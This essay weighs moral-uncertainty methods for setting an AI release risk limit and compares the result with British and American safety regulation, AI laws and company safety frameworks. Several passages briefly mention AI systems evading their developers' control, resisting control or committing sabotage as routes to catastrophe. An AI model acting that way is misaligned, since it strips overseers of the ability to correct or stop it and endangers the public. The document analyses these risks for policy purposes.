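Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the informal negotiation with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each theory would get if the talks failed. Each theory's gain, *g*, is an option's value minus the value of the disagreement point. With the credences in the example, the rule chooses the policy, or lottery over policies, that gives the largest value of

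*g*<sub>1</sub><sup>0.4</sup> × *g*<sub>2</sub><sup>0.3</sup> × *g*<sub>3</sub><sup>0.3</sup>,

provided that no theory does worse than at the disagreement point. Doubling all of one theory's values multiplies every product by the same amount, so the rule needs no comparison of stakes. Splitting a theory into two identical versions also changes nothing, because their exponents add up.

If the disagreement point gives every theory 0, staged release has a product of 0.8<sup>0.4</sup> × 1<sup>0.3</sup> × 0.5<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 0.74. Every other policy gives at least one theory no gain, so its product is 0. But theories do not literally negotiate, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that no obvious fact settles what would happen if negotiations failed. They consider setting the disagreement point at each theory's worst outcome, the random dictator outcome, or an outside default such as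 doing nothing. The choice makes a large difference in the example.

| Disagreement point | Result |
|---|---|
| Each theory's worst outcome | Staged release |
| Random dictator | 98% chance of staged release, 2% of requiring consent |
| Coin flip between release at up to 29% and requiring consent | 85% chance of staged release, 15% of requiring consent |
| No release without public consent | No release without public consent |
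| Release at up to a 29% risk | Release at up to a 29% risk |

In the last two rows, one theory already has its best outcome, so its delegates lose from any deal. A starting point of withholding the model lets 30 rights delegates overrule the other 70, although it may look neutral. A company that says it will release the model anyway gives the same power to the living-people theory's delegates.

The list of options can matter as much. Suppose someone adds a fourth policy of releasing without safeguards, which scores 0.9, −10 and −10. It scores below release at up to 29% on all three theories, so nobody would choose it. But if the disagreement point is each theory's worst score on the whole list, adding this policy lowers it to 0, −10 and −10. Release at up to 29% then wins, with a product of about 3.98 against about 3.80 for staged release. Measured from −10, the two cautious theories gain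 almost as much from release at up to 29% as from staged release, so the living-people theory's preference decides the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would fix this by setting the disagreement point without dominated options, meaning those that another option matches or beats on every theory, which makes staged release win again.

Removing the compromise causes a different problem, because the rule then produces odds instead of a limit. If the only options are release at up to 29% risk and the consent policy, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the rule recommends a lottery with a 40% chance of the first and a 60% chance of the second. The same happens with a yes-or-no decision about releasing one model.

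| Risk of extinction | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| Below one in a million | 100% |
| One in a million to 0.1% | 70% |
| 0.1% to 29% | 40% |
| Above 29% | 0% |

A developer should not draw lots to decide on a model with a 28% chance of killing everyone. Newberry and Ord's plurality vote avoids the lottery and gives a limit of 0.1%.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related objection to the Nash rule. In their example, James is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more, and wants to split his donations between them. The rule can recommend a split, but it ranks giving the whole sum to one cause, chosen by a suitably weighted coin flip, as equally good, because the ranking depends only on expected value under each theory. Few people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin flip. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rank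 the Nash rule below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. For the panel, that is the living-people theory, which sets the limit at 29%. Gustafsson and Torpman defended the rule in 2014, partly because it doesn't require comparing stakes across theories. To stop people from changing the result by splitting a theory into versions, they proposed counting two versions as one theory only if a person is certain that they will never face a choice on which the versions disagree.

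That test does not help the panel much. Two versions of the living-people theory with limits of 29% and 26.5% disagree about a model with a 28% risk, so they count as separate theories. If each version has a credence of 0.2, the future-people and rights theories tie for the highest credence, and the limit falls to either 0.1% or one in a million.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, now rejects the rule for another reason. Imagine a panel split evenly between two theories. A forthcoming paper will move its credences to 60% and 40%, but the panel doesn't know in which direction. It will then choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a bold one worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option either way. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it, so planning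 to be bold has an expected value of

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. The panel would therefore be following a plan that it knows has a lower expected value than the safe plan under either theory. Gustafsson gets the same result from a longer example in which the available options do not depend on what the paper says.

My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible, again gives the panel a limit of 0.1% for a yes-or-no release decision. It also fails Gustafsson's test. The Borda rule and equalising variance fail it too when they consider only the options available at the time.

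Expected choiceworthiness passes the test as long as the panel never changes how it converts one theory's values into another's. Gustafsson finds all such conversions arbitrary but concludes that the rule might still be the best. His argument gives a panel using the rule good reason to set its conversions in advance and keep them, even if it cannot fully justify them.

### Dividing resources among theories

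If each moral theory controls its own resources, the theories need not compete over every decision. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* divides a person's resources among theories in proportion to her credence in each, and lets the theories trade and make contracts. In an example published by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, J has 40% credence in a theory that favours donating to help future generations and 60% in one that favours global health. She could split her donations between the two causes in the same proportions. Under both theories, a certain donation is at least as good as a gamble with the same average size, so the split is at least as good as a lottery that gives one cause the whole sum with 40:60 odds.

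The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* tentatively prefers this kind of bargaining to expected choiceworthiness, which it argues would push donors towards a fanatical focus on the long-term future. Its conclusion conflicts with Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's, though bargaining is most attractive when there is money to divide, as when donors allocate funds.

A single irreversible release is much harder to divide. Suppose the living-people delegates controlled four of the next ten releases and the other delegates controlled six. If the living-people delegates used their whole 29% limit on their four, no amount of caution over the other six would remove that risk. Trading over time doesn't solve the problem either. The living-people delegates could promise to be careful later in return for a risky release now, but they couldn't keep the promise if that release killed everyone.

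A developer can still divide the resources and time around a release among the delegates. The living-people delegates might accept a later launch in return for 40% of the company's computing power for medical research. The future-people delegates could use their share for safety work, and the rights delegates could use theirs to consult the public. Such trades would make a strict limit less bad according to the living-people theory, but the panel would still have to choose the limit.

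### A working parliament for donations

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built an online Moral Parliament Tool that allocates money among 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Users assign delegates to worldviews, which combine moral theories with attitudes to risk, and choose how the delegates reach a decision. The tool scores each project by how far it promotes what each worldview values.

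One project, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of existential threats to help pass safety laws. In a test with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting, in which delegates may approve several options. After Rethink Priorities made the value of success ten times larger, the fund did well under the first two methods but still not under approval voting. The fund's value under the person-affecting worldview does not depend on how valuable the future is.

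In another test, the delegates represented the effective altruism movement. About two-thirds were utilitarians, roughly in line with a 2019 survey. The nine projects included work on AI risk and pandemics. The delegates and projects stayed the same each time, so the differences in results came entirely from the method. My Favourite Theory strongly favoured projects to prevent global catastrophes, expected choiceworthiness funded AI and shrimp welfare, ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and Nash bargaining spread the money widely.

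Nobody seems to have used the tool to set a risk limit for an AI release. It would need changes first, because a yes-or-no release decision can't be split the way money can be split across causes. Rethink Priorities also warns that theories of duty may not suit the tool, because they are often about what is permissible, while the tool gives every project an amount of value. This problem is bigger for setting a risk limit than for dividing money, because under many rights theories, imposing the risk at all is objectionable.

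### Fanaticism, stability and manipulation

The parliament's main protection against fanaticism is that a theory with a credence of one in 1,000 gets one delegate in 1,000, however high its stakes. If the scores for the three policies were on a common scale, expected choiceworthiness would also choose staged release, which would score 0.77, compared with 0.48 for requiring consent and 0.40 for release at up to 29%. But if the rights theory's stakes were just over three times larger, expected choiceworthiness would switch to requiring consent, while the parliament and the Nash rule would still choose staged release. Keeping the same choice is an advantage only if the larger stakes are exaggerated. If violating rights really is that much worse, the parliament ignores something important.

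The Nash rule can still produce fanatical results. Suppose a mainstream theory has 99% credence and a fringe theory has 1%, and they rank two options in opposite orders. On the mainstream theory, failing to agree is worse than either option by more than 99 times the difference in value between them. On the fringe theory, failing to agree is no worse than the option it ranks lower. The Nash rule then chooses the fringe theory's favourite, because the mainstream delegates would concede almost anything to reach agreement. This could happen if failing to agree meant that a rival's reckless release killed everyone, and the fringe theory counted human extinction as good.

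Maximin, which picks the option whose worst score on any theory is least bad, would also choose staged release if the scores were comparable. But Szabo and colleagues call it extremely vulnerable to fanaticism because it ignores credences, so a theory that hardly anyone believes can block an option as easily as one that most people believe.

Some of the rules also give different limits depending on how someone asks the question. The table assumes that each theory permits only the one it ranks highest of the three policies, and that the Nash rule uses each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point.

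| Rule | Release or withhold | Choice among three policies |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 29% | 29% |
| My Favourite Option | 0.1% | 29% |
| Moral parliament | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Nash bargaining | Odds, but no limit | 0.1% |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the same weakness in the Nash rule with the example of Jenny, who is equally unsure between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to prevent extinction or to help homeless people. Utilitarianism puts far more weight on the donation, and common-sense morality on not killing. If Jenny applies the rule to each decision separately, she flips a coin for each, with an average value of 0 on both theories. If she applies it to both together, she lets the two die and funds extinction prevention, which is worth 9 on both. A panel should therefore set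 one policy for a series of releases, so that delegates have something to trade. Newberry and Ord warn that bundling every decision would be too complicated to be useful, but a policy for a few years of frontier releases seems manageable.

A parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three equal delegations rank options A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a two-thirds majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect, but cite work by the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggesting that cycles are almost unavoidable for an approach that avoids fanaticism. An approach that avoids both must be timid, which means refusing to accept even a tiny reduction in the chance of a good outcome for an enormous increase in its value. The three-policy example has no cycle, because staged release beats release at up to 29% by 60 votes to 40 and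 beats the consent policy by 70 to 30.

Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates vote honestly, but not that the company describes the options honestly. Besides choosing favourable credences, a company could claim that staged release would deliver much less to living people, lowering that policy's score from 0.8 to 0.45. There would then be no deal that all the delegates preferred to the lottery, so they would vote for their favourites, and release at up to 29% risk would win with 40 votes. The other 60 delegates could stop it by voting together, but they see no reason to because they expect a lottery. A final vote between each pair of policies would prevent this, because staged release would still win both of its contests.

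## Comparing the result with regulatory risk limits

Several of the methods gave the example panel a limit of 0.1% on the chance of extinction. Spread evenly over ten years, that is one in 10,000 a year, which is also the highest risk of death that British safety regulators usually let an industry impose on a member of the public. They are far stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once. Lowering their limit for 50 deaths in proportion to the number killed gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths.

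### Three bands of risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", like the small risks people ignore in daily life. People tolerate risks in the middle band for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, as long as the operator keeps those risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

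| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million a year |

These figures are one person's yearly risk of death, not the chance of an accident. HSE describes them as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries stay well below them. In construction, for example, about one worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000. HSE has since begun reviewing its guidance on ALARP, but said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

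ALARP has more practical effect than the limits. Under a 1949 court ruling, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No court has said how large a disproportion counts as gross. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) uses a factor of ten as its starting point for high risks. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so an operator creating a high risk might have to spend up to £10 million for each death it could prevent.

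This rule would be very demanding if applied to AI. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. With the same figures, a developer would have to adopt the measure unless it cost more than £80 billion, even if the model already met its risk limit. That threshold is in 2001 prices and would be higher if the calculation gave weight to future generations.

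The factor of ten is harder to justify when a safety measure leads to other people's deaths. In the earlier example, a six-month delay led to 500,000 deaths and was worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 16,000. If the benefit were multiplied by ten, a reduction of only one in 160,000 would justify the delay, but the patients' lives would be treated as worth a tenth as much as everyone else's. ONR asks operators to balance linked risks in such cases.

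ONR also stresses that the duty to reduce risk applies in all three bands, whereas no law requires a risk to be tolerable. Most of its numerical targets are guidance for inspectors. When ONR judges whether an operator has done enough, it considers only what the operator controls. If stopping work at one site would increase the risk at another, ONR takes that into account separately when deciding what to do. Under such a regime, an AI developer could not meet its duty by pointing out that a rival would release a similar model, although the regulator might still take this into account.

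### Nuclear power

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets two targets for each kind of harm from accidents at a British nuclear site. The higher target is the upper limit of tolerable risk, and the lower is an objective below which inspectors will not usually press for improvements.

| Harm from accidents at one site | Limit | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
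| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's existing risk of accidental death or of fatal cancer. At American death rates from the 1980s, this came to about one in two million a year for accidental death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries, also lists two American engineering targets. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000. These targets limit how often equipment fails, so they are not directly comparable to a person's risk of death.

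American nuclear operators have also had to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty that ONR treats as essentially the same as ALARP. The commission now plans to end that guidance, according to SEJ's *U.S. to Overhaul Radiation Safety Rules to Spur Nuclear Expansion* (2026). ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) describes it as a foundational principle, in use for 50 years, that other countries have adopted. Without it, an operator that met the numerical limits would have less reason to reduce exposure further.

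ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans an attack deliberately, whereas equipment such as a pump fails at a steady rate. It relies instead on the government's assessment of threats and on how attractive and vulnerable each target is. A terrorist who uses an AI model to make a biological weapon is this kind of adversary, and an AI system that resisted control might be one too. Nuclear regulators therefore offer a numerical precedent for accidents, but not for most of the ways AI might cause extinction.

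### One in a billion per flight-hour

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each "catastrophic failure condition" should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less. Such a condition is a failure of the aircraft's systems that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to each condition separately, so it is not the permitted chance of a crash, though people often quote it that way.

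According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the number comes from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion per hour. Someone who flies 100 hours a year on aircraft that only just meet the overall target has a risk of up to one in 100,000 a year from system failures. That is ten times HSE's "broadly acceptable" level, and it excludes crashes with other causes.

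A developer copying the aviation rule would need a list of every route to catastrophe. If there were 100 routes and each had a 0.001% risk, the total would be about 0.1%. Aircraft engineers can draw up such a list because they know what each system is for and what happens when it fails. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of functions, so a developer could meet every separate limit and still miss a failure that leads to catastrophe.

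The FAA also combines its one-in-a-billion limit with other safety rules. It requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient evidence if experience shows that the failure can happen. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it lets manufacturers rely on strict development procedures to prevent design errors. For some cabin safety equipment, it sets design requirements instead of probabilities because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the Concorde programme, and the FAA has kept it because aircraft built under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

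At a discussion convened by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, some experts doubted that AI regulators can borrow limits of this kind, because frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has little history of incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began to discuss limits for it. That is a good reason to start discussing limits for AI, but nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves and combine their failure rates, whereas nobody yet knows which parts of an AI model to test in the same way.

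### Rights, costs and good practice

HSE is unusually open about the moral ideas behind its limits. It describes three kinds of criteria that regulators use. An equity-based criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which in practice means capping the risk to any individual. A utility-based criterion compares the benefits of a safety measure with its cost. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances.

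HSE thinks equity, utility and technology are each inadequate as the only criterion. Equity alone can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at enormous expense. Utility alone sets no upper limit on risk and leaves out the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable. Technology alone would require a furniture workshop to be as clean as a medicine factory. HSE therefore uses equity to set the upper limit and relies mainly on utility below it, with good practice as a guide throughout.

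This resembles a compromise that delegates in a moral parliament might reach. Those who believe in rights get a firm limit on the risk to each person, while those who care about total welfare decide most cases below that limit. The utilitarian part also favours caution, because it can require a safety measure that costs several times what it is worth. HSE says its boundaries come from "much deliberation and negotiation" and reflect what the people involved value, as a parliament's decision would.

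But HSE did not ask how likely each moral view is to be true. Rights control the upper band regardless of how much credence anyone gives them, and a panel that gave rights a credence of 1% would have no reason to adopt the same arrangement. The scheme is useful evidence for a regulator that people with different moral views can live with one set of rules, but not that the rules give each view its proper weight.

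The utility-based criterion is also narrower than utilitarianism. Regulators use it to decide whether an operator should spend more on safety, and they usually take for granted that the chemical plant or railway is worth having. For an AI release, the main question is whether it should go ahead at all. A developer could reduce a model's risk as far as was reasonably practicable and still have no good reason to release it.

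The equity-based criterion has a different weakness. It protects people, such as those who live next to a factory, from bearing an unfair share of a risk. Extinction would affect everyone, so the person most at risk is hardly worse off than anyone else. A limit on individual risk is no stricter when a hazard threatens all of humanity than when it threatens one village.

HSE also considers factors other than individual risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low, because the public expected a very high standard of care from organisations looking after young people. HSE also calls for more caution when harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations. It accepts that some consequences may be too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood",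 which, taken literally, would rule out any AI release that might cause extinction.

### From 50 deaths to eight billion

By HSE's standard for individual risk, an extinction risk of one in a million a year is on the boundary of broadly acceptable, even though it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people. A single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works, is intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE developed the criterion with graphs known as FN-curves, which show how often accidents kill at least *N* people. To extend the criterion to larger disasters, one can draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so that an accident that kills twice as many people may happen only half as often. The limit then equals

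(50 / *N*) × 1/5,000 a year.

For eight billion deaths, this gives 1.25 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, or 1.25 in a trillion. An extinction risk at the individual "broadly acceptable" level is 800,000 times higher. The table applies other regulatory rules to extinction in the same way. None of the regulators intended their rules to be used this way, and the ten-year figures assume a constant risk.

| Rule applied to extinction | Limit per year | Limit over ten years |
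|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for an individual | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 80 billion |
| ONR's limit for 100 deaths, extended | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 800 billion |
| ONR's objective for 100 deaths, extended | 1 in 800 trillion | 1 in 80 trillion |

The panel's 0.1% limit is at the top of this table. Even the one-in-a-million limit that the example gave to the rights theory is 80,000 times looser than HSE's extended criterion. If the extension is sound, every method of combining the theories produced a far too lenient limit.

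There are several reasons to doubt this comparison. HSE based its criterion on one case, a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. It also treats the criterion less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests. It later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion.

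The slope of the line is also a moral choice. A straight line with this slope treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as equivalent to ten that kill 100 each. Some regulators prefer a steeper line because they think one large disaster is worse than several smaller ones that kill the same number of people in total. If doubling the deaths cut the permitted frequency to a quarter, HSE's criterion would imply an extinction limit of about 8 in 10<sup>21</sup> a year. People who care about future generations have a reason to want a steeper line at the end, where the last survivors die, but not necessarily between 50 deaths and 5,000.

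The most serious problem is deciding what counts as one activity. Suppose everyone in the world lived in one of 160 million groups of 50, each beside its own chemical plant. If each plant had a one-in-10,000 chance a year of killing all its neighbours, it would meet both the individual limit and the criterion for 50 deaths. Together, the plants would kill about 800,000 people a year. One AI system with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing extinction has the same expected death toll, but HSE's extended criterion would allow it only 0.01 expected deaths a year.

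The plants are together allowed to kill more people because they count as separate activities, and each presumably benefits the people around it. AI could benefit everyone, so it seems unfair to give it the same allowance as one chemical plant. Someone who counts only the welfare of living people can therefore reasonably reject the straight-line extension. But someone who also counts future people can reply that the 160 million plants would never all explode in the same year, so humanity would survive them.

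Another approach is to compare an AI's risk with the natural risk of extinction. According to the estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, natural hazards have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If the natural risk were just under that bound, HSE's "broadly acceptable" level would allow an AI to nearly double it. If regulators instead applied the American nuclear rule and let AI add no more than 0.1% to the natural risk, the limit would be at most one in 870 million a year. A limit based only on natural hazards avoids extrapolating from chemical plants, but if war and engineered pandemics already make extinction much more likely, it could stop an AI that would reduce the total danger.

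### Two precedents for risks to everyone

Scientists have twice had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the world. The first was the atomic bomb, which Teller feared might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put the chance slightly below that.

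About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. If Compton did accept this limit, he did so during a war in which he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By the same reasoning, an AI product with more ordinary benefits would need a lower limit.

The figure is weak evidence of what Compton thought. In his 1956 memoir, he wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which suggests a limit of zero. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later denied that there was ever a real chance of igniting the atmosphere. The scientists' technical report argued that a runaway reaction was impossible on reasonable assumptions, rather than estimating a probability of three in a million. Even if Compton gave Buck the number, he and a few colleagues chose it without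 asking anyone else whose life was at stake.

The second case concerned particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the Earth into matter of its own kind. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also used the survival of the Moon and stars, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years, to calculate an upper bound on the risk. One group put the chance of catastrophe below two in 100 million.

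Kent (2004), in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, objected that such a bound was not nearly reassuring enough. With six billion people alive, two in 100 million allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The most conservative bound from another group allowed for 60,000. Kent compared these figures with official policy on radiation and concluded that a consistent limit would be about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, even if future generations were given no weight. Extending ONR's objective for 100 deaths gives a similar limit.

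Kent objected that people had treated a weak upper bound on the risk as enough by itself, when the main reason to think the collider safe was a strong theoretical argument. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous. AI developers have neither a theory that rules out catastrophe nor billions of years of natural experiments. Kent's comparison also works best for experiments that have modest benefits and can be delayed. A collider that might have cured most diseases would have raised the harder question of how many expected deaths its benefits could justify.

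### What AI law specifies

HSE's criterion for chemical plants sets both a severity (50 deaths) and a probability (one in 5,000 a year). The main AI laws either set only a severity or leave both to the developer.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must say in advance how they will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable. They normally define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers must also allow a safety margin, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the code doesn't set a maximum number of deaths or a maximum probability, so two companies could sign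 it and use very different limits.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is more specific about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must have one of several causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. A material risk is presumably more than a negligible one, but the law gives no number, and it does not forbid releasing a model whose risk exceeds some level.

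The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than California's law. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and banned releases that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. A court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Neither version sets a maximum probability of critical harm.

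In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. A judge in Washington could then halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let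 Washington block?* (2026).

| Rule | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion for major industrial sites | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| ONR's limit for nuclear sites | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None: "foreseeable and material" |
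| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None: "unreasonable" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None: "foreseeable, imminent" |

In the draft bill, "imminent" refers to how soon the harm might happen, not how likely it is. Suppose evaluators found a 5% chance that a model would cause extinction, but probably not for eight years. That risk is 50 times the panel's limit, yet a court might well decide it was not imminent. A biological attack that took several years to prepare could fall outside the test for the same reason.

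Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft AI bill is much weaker than another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's policies "sensible", but after safety advocates criticized the bill, the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

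AI laws are not unusual in leaving out a probability. Most of Britain's nuclear limits are also guidance, and the one in 5,000 figure is not in statute. The bigger difference is in the burden of proof. A British nuclear operator must show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce a risk, whereas under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release its model unless the government could show that disaster was imminent.

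Lawmakers could keep a flexible legal test and ask a regulator to publish a probability as guidance. If the regulator used HSE's figure for 50 deaths and treated each frontier model as a separate industrial site, 20 models could together have a 0.4% chance a year of causing such a disaster. The regulator would still need to set a much lower figure for extinction, because every AI law in the table that specifies a severity has a single threshold and so treats 100 serious injuries and eight billion deaths alike.

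## Comparing the result with AI companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have each published a safety framework, which describes the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. None of these companies states the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept, so we can't directly compare the frameworks with the example panel's 0.1% limit on extinction risk. We first have to infer a limit from the companies' tests, from a model of the harm those tests would allow, or from their leaders' forecasts and decisions.

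### What the frameworks require

| Framework | Harm named | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | The company judges that the benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
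| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harm "at severe scale" | A company body accepts the argument that the model is safe |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | With safeguards, the model gives no significant help towards such an attack |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests |
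| Microsoft, February 2025 | Threats to national security or large-scale public safety | The company can sufficiently mitigate the risk |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four capability thresholds. One covers models that would significantly help people with a basic technical education make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the few specialists able to design new types. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

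*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For cyber risk, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". This threshold refers directly to harm, as a risk limit does, but DeepMind does not say how much harm is severe. A model could therefore be High at OpenAI without reaching DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

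### When competitors go ahead

OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Meta promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, but this promise no longer applies once a rival's model can enable the same attack.

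Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that it had already dropped a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

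Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless, which is probably the most likely case. Both promises also cover only models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but could not automate research would not trigger either promise, although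 Anthropic says it will keep strong safeguards on such models.

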